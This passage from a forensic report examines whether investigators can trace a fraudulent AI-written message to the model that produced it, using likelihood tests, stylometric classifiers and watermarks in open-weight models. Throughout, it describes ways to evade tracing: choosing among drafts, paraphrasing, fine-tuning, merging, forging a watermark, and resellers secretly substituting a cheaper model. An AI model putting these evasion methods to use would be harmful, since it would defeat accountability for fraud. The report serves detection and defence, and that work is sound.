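Logarithmic growth in the required text is less reassuring when the candidates are close relatives. Suppose that two fine-tunes of B differ by an average of 0.001 nats per token, and the responder's fraudulent message is 250 tokens long. The message gives her 0.25 nats, which moves even odds to about 1.3 to 1. She would need about 6,900 tokens to reach 1,000 to 1, and nearly 700 more each time a list of such relatives doubled. Radvand and colleagues' guarantee is stricter still, because halving the minimum distance between models quadruples the length of text it requires. As people publish more fine-tunes, the true source is also likely to have closer relatives, which increases the amount of text an investigator needs more than the longer list does. Two models that give every text the same probability, such as a file and a renamed copy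 of it, cannot be told apart by their output.

It is hard to say how far apart related models are in practice. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distances from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 passages. The median distance between a fine-tune and its base was 0.40 bits per byte (a bit is 0.69 nats, and a byte is roughly one letter). Versions of the same model saved 1,000 training steps apart, late in training, differed by only 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte.

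The first figure is surely too optimistic. Taken literally, it means that 25 letters could separate a typical fine-tune from its base at odds of 1,000 to 1. But the passages came from a standard training collection, not from the models themselves, and the distances are approximations. A model's probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the responder doesn't have. Classifiers that work from the text alone do much worse. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), they told pairs of related Llama models apart 61 to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Unrelated models may also be getting harder to separate, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that convergence between models makes the source much harder to name.

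If the true source is missing from the list, more text can make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose she is choosing between the two models in the counterexample, but the strings come from a third, which produces odd lengths three times in four. Each sample favours the second model by an average of 0.11 nats, so after about 64 samples she has odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the second model, though it wrote none of them. She could check whether that model fits the data at all. It should produce about 53 odd-length strings in 64, and she has about 48. But it would produce that few roughly 6% of the time, so 64 samples might not alert her to the problem, though several hundred would.

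Radvand and colleagues have a separate test for this situation, to determine whether a text came from a given model or an unknown source. It compares how improbable the text is under that model with how improbable the model's own writing would be. The guarantee against false accusations holds only if the unknown source differs on this measure. A fine-tune that writes slightly more predictably than its parent can still score the same as the parent.

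In *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) ask whether a suspect model wrote most of the samples in a collection of computer code, or very few of them. They consider this intractable from samples alone, because there are too many possible texts to compare frequencies directly, so their tool also uses the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the samples. With about 2,000 samples, it ranks a collection mostly from the suspect above one mostly from another model at least 90% of the time, if the suspect's share of the two collections differs by at least 70 percentage points. This could help someone who has seized a large archive, but not a responder who has only one message.

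In practice, the theorem's adversary corresponds to whoever decides which outputs others see. In the counterexample, an operator who withheld two-thirds of the second model's strings, all of them odd in length, could make the rest match the first model exactly, and no amount of text would then reveal the source. For long texts from very different models, this would take an impractical number of drafts, but closely related models would require far fewer.

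Most operators probably have no such plan. But a fraudster who asks for twenty drafts, sends the most persuasive one and rewrites its opening still changes the statistics of the text. The responder can't correct for his choices because she never sees the drafts he rejected.

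## How much does the style of a text reveal about its model?

Even if an investigator can't calculate how likely each candidate model was to write a text, she can look for the candidates' habits in it using only samples of their writing. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (2025) found that models differ slightly in how often they use particular words and grammatical forms, and that members of one family, such as the Llama models with 13 and 65 billion parameters, have similar habits. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) uses controlled training experiments to study how these unintended fingerprints arise. Modarres and colleagues cite it as evidence that a different random start or a different order of training data can be enough to give models different fingerprints.

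### How a classifier learns a model's habits

Modarres and colleagues collected replies from 19 models in eight families to 799 prompts. Most prompts were open-ended, and about 95% of the replies were longer than 50 words. The main test used one model per family: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

They turned each reply into four sets of numbers. The first describes layout with 25 numbers, including counts of words, headings, list items and commas. The second covers grammar and vocabulary. A program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and counts sequences of up to three labels. This set also includes measures such as how many words appear only once. The third covers word choice by counting single words, pairs of words and runs of three to five characters, with more weight given to items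 that appear in few replies. The fourth is an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a separate OpenAI model calculates from the whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Their classifier was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for every number and every candidate. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers for a text, candidate k gets the score

sₖ = bₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + …

and its probability is e^sₖ divided by the sum of e^s over all the candidates. If Llama uses a lot of headings, training gives headings a positive weight for Llama. Suppose one of eight candidates scores 2 on a new text and the other seven score 0. Since e² is about 7.4, the first gets a probability of 7.4/14.4, or 51%, and the others get 7% each. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even if none of the eight wrote the text.

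Modarres and colleagues divided the prompts into five groups, keeping all the replies to a prompt in the same group. They trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group, so that it was always tested on new prompts.

### What survives editing

They then altered the replies to make the model harder to identify. "Cleaning" cut up to 15 words from each end of a reply and removed its formatting, capitalization, punctuation and emojis. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o mini rewrote the whole reply. The table shows the percentage of texts that the classifier assigned to the right model. Guessing would give 12.5%.

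| Evidence | Raw text | Cleaned | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52% | 26% | 48% | 23% |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 61% | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| Word choice | 80% | 68% | 68% | 54% |
| Embedding | 66% | 51% | 58% | 42% |
| All four | 81% | 67% | 72% | 56% |

Word choice alone identifies the model almost as well as all four sets together. Paraphrasing hardly affected the layout evidence, probably because GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep the arrangement of paragraphs and lists. After both treatments, the classifier was still more than four times as accurate as guessing, but it named the wrong model for 44% of the texts. All the paraphrases came from one model, so they don't show what happens when a person edits the text.

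If a person writes a text and a model only polishes it, the text may show little of the model's style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) draws that distinction in its title. When a model did all the writing, measures of style separated its text from human text with over 90% accuracy for most models, but only 79% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

### Length, task and language

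The responder's fraudulent message is 250 tokens long, which is fewer than 200 words. Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on short extracts from replies of at least 400 words, after paraphrasing and cleaning. The classifier was right about 22% of the time with 50 words from the beginning or middle of a reply, about 27% with the last 50 words, and about 50% with the full reply.

The writing task matters even more. When the classifier was trained on three collections of prompts and tested on a fourth, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%. In one of those collections, accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice and 88% for creative writing, but 36% for rewriting a supplied passage and 39% for combining notes. So a fraudster who asks for a persuasive message from scratch leaves much more evidence of which model they used than one who pastes in a bank's genuine email and asks for a new version.

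These averages combine very different results for different models. When the task was combining notes, the classifier recognised all of Claude Haiku's texts and 90% of Llama 4's, but no more than 40% from any of the other six models. It must have attributed the texts it got wrong to other models, possibly including Claude Haiku, so recognising all of Claude Haiku's texts doesn't make it reliable when it labels a text as Claude Haiku's.

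Knowing the prompt would help, because the investigator could give it to every candidate, average the embeddings of their replies and subtract that average to remove much of the task's effect on the text. Modarres and colleagues reached 49% on rewriting and 53% on combining notes this way. They treat it as a diagnostic rather than a practical method, since an investigator with a single message rarely knows the prompt.

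Models have recognisable habits in other languages too, but a classifier has to learn them separately for each language. Modarres and colleagues reached 86% accuracy in Persian and 84% in Chinese when they trained and tested in the same language, but between 20% and 39% when they tested in a different one. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in machine-written books in six languages. Most methods scored close to zero in a language they hadn't trained on, and the best was a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model.

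### Telling relatives apart

Identifying the model family behind a text is much easier than identifying the exact model. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a logistic regression on embeddings identified the right family for 80.4% of texts but the right model for only 49.6%.

Within a model family, Modarres and colleagues' results depended heavily on which two models they compared. Their lowest Llama result, 61%, was for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and it fell to 55% after paraphrasing and cleaning. They separated two releases of Mistral Small 94% of the time. Models of different sizes from the same release were often harder to separate than models from different releases.

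A student model's text can be easy to tell from its teacher's. A classifier did so with 75% accuracy for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. However, it had trained on samples from both models in each pair, so these figures apply only to an investigator who already has the student.

For fine-tunes, Modarres and colleagues trained LoRA add-ons for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,200 maths examples at a time, then applied each add-on at strengths from 5% to 100%. At strength α the model's weights are

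W₀ + αΔW

where W₀ is the original weights and ΔW the full change that LoRA learned. Using word choice alone, and averaging over all the strengths, they told the fine-tune from its base 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. The fine-tunes became easier to recognise as the strength increased. Neighbouring strengths were much harder to separate, at 52% for Llama and 57% for Qwen, where guessing gives 50%.

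An accuracy of 60% on such a pair is weak evidence. It only raises even odds to 1.5 to 1, so a responder who blamed F instead of B on that basis would be wrong 40% of the time.

### When the true model is not on the list

All of these tests include the true model among the candidates, which Modarres and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. The problem is mildest when the text comes from a new version of a familiar model. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested whether they could identify the model family behind texts of roughly 90 to 220 words. Their method, ATLAS, was correct for 99.7% of texts from the versions it was trained on and 84.3% of texts from newer ones. When the subject matter was also new, accuracy fell to 74.3%. The best rival methods fell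 to 72% and 65%, although several had scored over 99% on the versions they were trained on.

ATLAS learns to imitate each model family instead of learning directly what separates them. For each family, it trains a separate LoRA add-on for one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict that family's text. It then checks which add-on best predicts the message, token by token, and limits how much any one token can count. The add-ons' probabilities substitute for those of closed models, which an investigator can't calculate directly.

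Text from private fine-tunes is harder to trace. *PhantomHunter* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral models on academic abstracts or on questions and answers, then trained a detector on some of the fine-tunes and tested it on others from a subject it hadn't seen. The detector told machine text from human text with an F1 above 96%, a score that is high only if a test finds most of the right texts and makes few false matches. Its average F1 for naming the right family out of three was only 61% to 81%, depending on the kind of text and the method of fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues advise against relying on the result alone to discipline a student, for example.

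Text from a distilled model can be attributed to the wrong developer. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on texts from six open models that other people had trained on one of the three. For each student model, it attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts to the teacher's family. Two of the students were Qwen and Llama models further trained on GPT, and it attributed both to GPT, but Qwen and Llama were not among its options. The test therefore shows that a teacher's style can survive distillation, but not that it outweighs the style of the model the student started from.

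The same classifier attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's to GPT. Ko and colleagues don't claim that either model is a distillation, but a responder whose list included only the three big closed families would probably blame the wrong company for a text from either model. ATLAS can return "none" when no add-on predicts a text better than plain Qwen2.5-7B, but it did so for at most 0.4% of the texts from Kimi, DeepSeek and the other widely used models in this test. It worked better on two less closely matching models, rejecting 68% of Falcon3's texts and 75% of Granite 3.0's.

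A more common way to build an open-set test is to give no answer when the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on books by ten models, leaving each model out of the training data in turn. The books averaged 49,000 words. With plenty of training books, four standard classifiers had average F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96 on books by models in the training data, and 0.28 to 0.49 on books by the omitted model. Several tended to attribute the omitted model's books to a related model. The researchers' own method, TRACE, uses a small language model to measure how predictable each successive word is, and looks for patterns in how this predictability changes. Its better variant scored 0.58 on books by omitted models. Adapting TRACE to texts under 10,000 tokens is still an open problem, so it would be of little use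 to the responder.

More training data doesn't reliably make a classifier better at rejecting unfamiliar models. In Greco and colleagues' tests, the XLM-RoBERTa classifier became worse at this in English, Italian and Chinese when it was trained on more books. They suggest that it may have become overconfident. A simpler classifier that counts words and characters was best at rejection in five of the six languages, although a similar one was among the worst on Shetty and colleagues' English books. Because results vary this much between benchmarks, an investigator can't assume that a method that does well on one will recognise unfamiliar models elsewhere.

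An investigator can add new models to her classifier as she learns about them. *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) tests classifiers that are trained on one new model at a time, which can make them worse at recognizing earlier ones. But she can't add a private fine-tune that she has never seen, and an unseen model is hardest to identify as unknown when it is closely related to one the classifier already covers. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports the same difficulty with fine-tuned image generators.

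### Style inherited from a conversation

A model's style also depends on the text that precedes its reply. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, considers a reseller who sends the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation to the model the customer paid for and the rest to a cheaper one. This saves 52% to 61% of the bill, because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message, so the later turns cost the most. The cheaper model is also harder to detect because it imitates the earlier replies.

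Tian used a classifier to flag replies that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had not written. Tian set it to wrongly flag about 5% of Sonnet's own replies, but it flagged 6% to 10%. It flagged 97% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when DeepSeek had taken over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. For open models that Tian ran locally, it fell only from 100% to 96%.

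Training the classifier on such takeovers raised detection to 83% for DeepSeek and 62% for Haiku. Detection stayed at 55% for MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data.

To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier replies and kept the customer's next request the same. With the original replies, the substitute model's taking over multiplied the classifier's odds in favour of the claimed model by about 680. Having another model restate those replies removed much of the effect. When the restatement was in a third model's style, the new reply became more like that third model's, which suggests that the substitute was picking up style rather than content. It copied very little verbatim. Similarly, a fraudster who pastes in an exchange written by Claude and asks F to continue it could unintentionally make F's message look more like Claude's.

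In Tian's proposed test, LINEUP, the auditor sends the same conversation history to the official model four times and ranks the suspect reply among the four new ones by how closely each resembles the official model's style. If the official model wrote the suspect reply, that reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. The test converts its place into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this suspicious from an honest reseller. Last place gives a p-value drawn at random between 0 and 0.2, so even if suspect replies always come last, their p-values fall below 0.05 only a quarter of the time.

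The auditor therefore combines several turns by adding up −2 ln p, where p is the p-value for each turn. With four turns, she rejects the reseller's claim if the total exceeds 15.5, which should happen to honest resellers 5% of the time. If the reseller's reply came last in all four turns, with a p-value of 0.1 each time, the total would be 18.4 and she would reject the claim.

Tian tested this with two closed models and six pairings of claimed model and substitute. After four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of the substitutions and wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest conversations. It took 16 calls to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. An ordinary classifier did almost as well on the same conversations, but only after Tian recalibrated it on honest conversations from the same period, which an auditor would rarely have.

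The fresh replies have to be collected promptly. When Tian collected them two to four days late, the test rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. A reseller who knows how the auditor scores replies can also generate several and send the one most like the official model's. In experiments with open models, choosing the best of eight replies lowered the detection rate from 90% to 78%.

LINEUP tests whether one named model wrote a reply, and it requires the whole conversation up to that point. The responder could use it on a chat log from a seized laptop, but not on a message on its own. If the named model were open, she could generate the fresh replies herself, provided she knew the operator's settings.

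### What one post could tell the responder

Suppose the responder trains a classifier on text from B and from models in other families, but has no samples from F, M, Q or S. If B wrote the fraudulent message from scratch and nobody edited it, the classifier would probably attribute it to B. But it would often attribute messages written by the other four to B as well, so she could reasonably conclude only that the message resembles the output of B's family.

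F is the best studied of the four, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that she couldn't be sure even of its family. With samples from F, she could try to tell it apart from B, but the LoRA results suggest that one message would provide little evidence unless the fine-tuning had changed F's style a lot.

None of these studies tests a merge directly, but the LoRA experiment comes close. Applying a fine-tune at strength α gives the same weights as averaging the base and the full fine-tune:

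W₀ + αΔW = (1 − α)W₀ + α(W₀ + ΔW)

Neighbouring averages were nearly indistinguishable, particularly for Llama. The comparison isn't exact, because those averages combined a fine-tune with its base, while M combines two fine-tunes. Still, a single post is unlikely to show that M wrote it rather than one of its parents.

Q would probably look like B. In Tian's tests with open models, switching to 8-bit weights was one of several changes that had little effect on LINEUP's classifier, with rejection rates close to those expected by chance. Q's 4-bit weights are a rougher copy, so this evidence is only suggestive.

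S is the most likely to mislead her, because if it kept B's style, she might look for a model with B's weights. If she had samples from S, she could probably tell it apart from B, as Modarres and colleagues told their students apart from their teachers.

More posts from the same source would help. If a classifier could tell F from B 60% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 51 posts would be right about 93% of the time. White and colleagues (2026) report a similar gain in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, using chat agents whose hidden instructions were new to the test. The test ranked a true match above a false one about 77% of the time, and 94% when it pooled 50 conversations from each agent. The responder would first need a reason to think that the same model wrote all the posts.

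## Can a watermark survive in a model that anyone can modify?

A developer can deliberately mark a model's text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but somebody with the right key can test for. Some closed models already have one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company is adding one to Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act, using a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Open models are harder to mark because the people who run them control how the text is produced and can change the weights.

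### How a key marks a text

Much of the research on marking open models builds on the red-green watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). For each token it writes, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. To add the watermark, the program combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the last few, to produce a random-looking number. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list, with a share g of the tokens, and a red list, with the rest. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. The program splits the vocabulary again for the next token.

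Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is green, the model will produce "large" 88% of the time. But if a red token already has a 99.9% probability, as it might in the middle of a famous title, the model will still produce it 99.3% of the time. Predictable text therefore carries a weaker signal, and a detector needs more text to find it.

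The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens and nobody used the key to write it, about gT of them should be green, with a standard deviation of √(Tg(1 − g)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count, G, is above that average:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, g is 0.25 and 80 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. That is above the threshold of 4 used in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At that threshold, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would be flagged by mistake.

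These error rates are approximate because they assume that the count follows a bell curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score produces more false positives than it should. In the example, the bell curve gives a chance of about one in 2 million that unmarked text would have 80 or more green tokens. If each token is green independently with a probability of 25%, the exact chance is about one in 450,000. Either figure is strong evidence, but an investigator who quoted the bell-curve figure in court would understate the chance of a false positive by a factor of more than four.

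Experiments on open models mostly use a much looser threshold, chosen to give a false positive rate of 1%. That corresponds to a z of about 2.3, or 65 green tokens out of 200.

### Moving the signal into the weights

A company that hosts a model can apply the watermark to every reply, though Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes certain sampling settings. With an open model, the user runs the program that picks the tokens, and the green-list step is part of that program, not of the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user can sample directly from the model's own probabilities and get unmarked text. This takes no extra work, and someone who runs the model with ordinary software would leave the step out without meaning to.

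The developer can instead change the weights before release so that the model favours green tokens by itself. One way is distillation, in which a copy of the model trains on text that the original generated with the green-list step switched on, or learns to match the original's altered probabilities. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about four hours on four GPUs for Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector recognised 98.7% of the copy's English texts, compared with 100% when the program added the mark during generation.

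The watermark lowered the student's quality. The perplexity of its English text, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 3.8 to 5.4. The student's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by roughly one to three percentage points.

A student also can't learn every rule. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, found that when the lists depended on the two preceding tokens, the detector ranked the student's text above unmarked text only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Their own method, OpenMark, trains the rule together with the model, so that the rule becomes one the model can learn. The detector then looks for the trained rule, and it recognised 92% of texts from Llama 3 8B.

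GaussMark takes a different approach and edits the weights directly. Its key is a list of random numbers, ξ, one for each weight in a chosen part of the model, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The developer adds each number to its weight. To test a text, the developer goes back to the original model and calculates the gradient, ∇, which gives the effect of a small increase in each chosen weight on the log-probability of the text. If the marked model wrote the text, moving the weights in the direction of ξ should make the text more likely, so ∇ and ξ should point partly the same way. The test measures this as

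ψ = (ξ · ∇) / (σ‖∇‖)

where ‖∇‖ is the length of the gradient. If the text has nothing to do with the key, ψ follows a standard bell curve exactly, whoever wrote the text. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false positive rate of 1% without any calibration on sample texts.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with a weak GaussMark and trains the model further. The training rewards text with a high ψ and penalises the model for straying from a collection of good writing, such as human text. For 200-token continuations of news articles, this raised the detection rate from 79% to 96% for Qwen3-4B and from 71% to 98% for Llama 2 7B.

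*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's final layer, a table of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. It adds an offset to this table that raises the scores of tokens on one of a fixed set of green lists, chosen using an estimate of what the passage is about. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so rewording a text should damage the watermark less than if the lists depended on the exact preceding word. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original. This makes good use of the evidence, but the typical detection score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so OpenStamp, unlike GaussMark, has no formula for the false positive rate.

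Anyone who has both the original table and the marked one can find the offset by subtracting one from the other. The developer therefore has to keep the original private, and Bakshi and colleagues say their method doesn't suit models whose original weights are already public. The same subtraction would reveal a GaussMark key.

### What fine-tuning does to the mark

Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their marked Llama model on German or on maths. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject used for fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. So if B carried this mark and somebody fine-tuned it in the same way to make F, a single text from F would usually pass as unmarked.

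Further training can erase a watermark even when nobody is trying to remove it. To find out why, Xue and colleagues trained a watermarked model further on different kinds of text. The mark survived training on watermarked text, but detection collapsed after training on ordinary text. Ordinary text doesn't contain extra green tokens, so a model that learns to imitate it gradually stops favouring them. OpenMark's training tries to prevent this by penalising the model if a small change to its weights, in the direction most likely to erase the mark, would greatly weaken the mark.

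OpenMark slows the loss of the watermark during fine-tuning but doesn't stop it. Its detection rate fell from 92% to 43% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths, and to 17% after 1,500 steps. For the best older method in the same test, detection fell to 22% and then 8%.

OpenStamp held up better when Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, which is one of the most common things people do with a base model. The table compares it with the other methods. All results are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate, but only rows with the same model and fine-tuning are directly comparable.

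| Watermark and model | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled red-green, Llama 3.1 8B | German | German text | 14% |
| Distilled red-green, Llama 3.1 8B | German | English text | 35% |
| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B | Maths, 300 steps | Web text | 43% |
| OpenMark, Llama 3 8B | Maths, 1,500 steps | Web text | 17% |
| Distilled red-green, Llama 2 7B | Instructions | News | 95% |
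| Distilled red-green, Llama 2 7B | Instructions | Answers to instructions | 9% |
| GaussMark, Llama 2 7B | Instructions | News | 78% |
| GaussMark, Llama 2 7B | Instructions | Answers to instructions | 30% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 7B | Instructions | News | 100% |
| OpenStamp, Llama 2 7B | Instructions | Answers to instructions | 70% |

The mark tends to be weakest on the kind of text the model was fine-tuned to write. This is a problem for the responder, because somebody who fine-tunes B on persuasive messages will probably use it to write them. Researchers who tested the model only on news articles could conclude that the mark had survived when it had largely disappeared from the persuasive messages.

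The method of fine-tuning also makes a large difference. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama 2 7B on maths for 2,500 steps. Detection on general text was still 99% when they used LoRA, but only 55% when they let every weight change. When they fine-tuned on a broad collection of web text instead, detection was 52% with LoRA and 22% without it. These figures use a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, and would be lower at 1%. Many fine-tunes on Hugging Face are LoRA add-ons for a narrow purpose, so the lowest detection rates probably don't apply to most of them.

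A developer could make the mark last longer by training it into the model on more text. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on the small, old GPT-2 design, using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 81% to 91%, compared with 48% for the shorter training. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, it was only 57% to 63%, compared with 47%. They warn that the longer training would be expensive for a large model and that the results might not carry over to one.

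More text from the same source can also make up for a weak mark. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced F's share of green tokens to 30%, compared with 25% in unmarked text. A 200-token message from F would have 60 green tokens on average, for a z of only 1.6, and would pass the 1% threshold about a quarter of the time. Ten such messages together would have about 600 green tokens out of 2,000, compared with 500 in unmarked text, for a z of about 5.2. The average z grows with the square root of the length, so a mark that is nearly useless for one message can provide strong evidence across many. But pooling works only if the messages come from the same model and some of its preference for green tokens remains.

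### Merging and quantization

Averaging a marked model with an unmarked one can remove the mark almost completely. Scharff and colleagues combined marked versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the unmarked original in equal parts. Detection fell from 89% to 34% for GaussMark, and from around 90% to 7% and 2% for two watermarks they had added by distillation. Detection of OpenMark fell from 92% to 28% in a similar test by Xue and colleagues.

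M is more likely to carry the mark, because both its parents come from B and would have inherited it. Scharff and colleagues tested nearly the same case by averaging a German fine-tune and a maths fine-tune of one marked model. With a mark from ordinary distillation, detection was 33% on English, 26% on German and 5% on maths. They count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, so if B became popular, merging would probably weaken the mark in some of its descendants even if no one wanted to hide anything.

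Their solution is to merge the model again and again while training the mark into it. If θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ is the weights of the copy in training, each step picks a random number α between 0.1 and 1 and forms a temporary merge:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

The training compares the merge's probabilities with those of the marked teacher and adjusts θ to bring them closer. It then discards the merge and picks a new α for the next step. Because most steps test the mark at partial strength, the copy can't do well with a mark that works only at full strength.

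In a model made by averaging the German and maths fine-tunes, this raised detection to 47% on English, 73% on German and 42% on maths. With SLERP, a merging method that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, the average gain was 25 percentage points and the largest was 51. Training had included only straight-line merges, so the protection carried over to a new merging method.

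Strangely, the merged model was easier to detect than either of its parents. On German text, the two parents reached only 17% and 40%. A likely reason is that the average of two fine-tunes of B is

B + ½(change to the first) + ½(change to the second)

so whatever each fine-tune did to damage the mark enters the merge at half strength. With a mark from ordinary distillation, though, the merge rarely did clearly better than its better parent.

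The training gives little protection against fine-tuning itself. For the German fine-tune, it raised detection from 14% to 17% on German text and lowered detection from 35% to 34% on English text. The training would help the responder recognise M but not F.

Quantization does much less harm. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 7B, detection at 4-bit precision was 100% for OpenStamp, 98% for the distilled red-green mark and 85% for GaussMark, each within about one percentage point of the result at full precision. Xue and colleagues found a larger effect on OpenMark, where detection fell from 92% to between 77% and 91%, depending on the quantization method. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that quantization methods are designed to change the model as little as possible, which also preserves the mark. If B carried one of these marks, Q would almost certainly carry it too.

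### Rewriting and forgery

Anyone can weaken the mark by rewriting the text, even without access to the weights. When Zhao and colleagues paraphrased MarkTune's text with a program, detection fell to about 85% after a light rewrite and 25% after a heavy one. OpenStamp reached 91% for Llama 2 7B and 79% for Mistral-7B after paraphrasing by another model, while OpenMark fell to 32% after one rewrite and 17% after three. These tests used different paraphrasers, so the figures can't establish which watermark is the most robust. But because a criminal can rewrite a message, failure to detect a watermark can be almost no evidence that the message came from somewhere else.

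An outsider can also put a model's mark on text that the model didn't write. For example, if the green list never changes, they can work it out by studying enough marked text and then choose words to fit it. Bakshi and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness by using several lists.

Gloaguen and colleagues don't consider forgery a fundamental problem for open models. They argue that a forged mark damages the reputation of a closed model's developer because it suggests that the company's safeguards failed. With an open model, anyone can bypass the safeguards and get harmful text that carries a genuine mark, so a mark on harmful text is little evidence of the developer's conduct. This is a good argument against blaming the developer, but a forged mark can still mislead an investigation. A genuine mark on the fraudulent message would correctly lead the responder to B and its derivatives, whereas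 a forged one would lead her to test and perhaps withdraw unrelated models while the real source stayed in use.

B's developer would struggle to prove its innocence. It has no logs of what other people's copies of B have written, so it can't show that none of them wrote the message. A low false positive rate wouldn't help, because it applies only to text that is independent of the key, as Zhao and colleagues specify for GaussMark and MarkTune, and a forger chooses words to fit the key. A z of 4.9 therefore makes coincidence very unlikely but doesn't measure how likely forgery is. The developer could publish the key so that others could check the result, but with a red-green watermark this would also make forgery easy.

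A mark can mislead even if nobody forged it. If a fraudster writes a message and asks B to improve it, the result may carry B's mark. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

### What B's mark would tell the responder

Suppose B's developer had watermarked B before release, and the developer's detector finds the watermark in the responder's message. If forgery and a chance match are unlikely, the responder can conclude that the message probably came from B or something made from it. A detector rarely flags text marked with a different key. Xue and colleagues marked three models separately and tested every detector on every model's text. Each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and between 0.4% and 1.3% of the others', close to the 1% expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues also found that the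 wrong key produced false matches at about the expected rate.

But F, M and Q inherit B's mark along with its weights, and even S may pick it up from B's outputs. The mark therefore identifies who released B but not which model wrote the message. The strength of the signal gives only a slight hint about which model did. In Scharff and colleagues' tests, the detector recognised about 99% of English texts from the marked model and 35% from its German fine-tune. If B and F behaved like this, a positive result would be only 2.8 times as likely for a message from B as for one from F. That is much too weak to decide between them, particularly if far more people use F than B for this kind of writing.

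If the test came back negative, she could nearly rule out B, assuming that nobody had rewritten the message, because B's own unedited text would fail only about 1% of the time. She couldn't rule out F, because its text would fail about 65% of the time. Nor could she treat the result as evidence for F, because text from an unrelated model would fail 99% of the time.

A developer could use a different key for each model it releases, so that its mark would distinguish a small version of B from a large one. It can't give each user a different key if everyone downloads the same file. The maker of F could add a second mark before publishing the model, but someone who makes a model for fraud has a strong reason not to.

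The responder would also need the developer's help. The key has to stay secret, and detection with GaussMark, MarkTune and OpenStamp also requires the original weights. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that developers offer detection as an online service, so the responder would have to trust the developer's answer about its own model.

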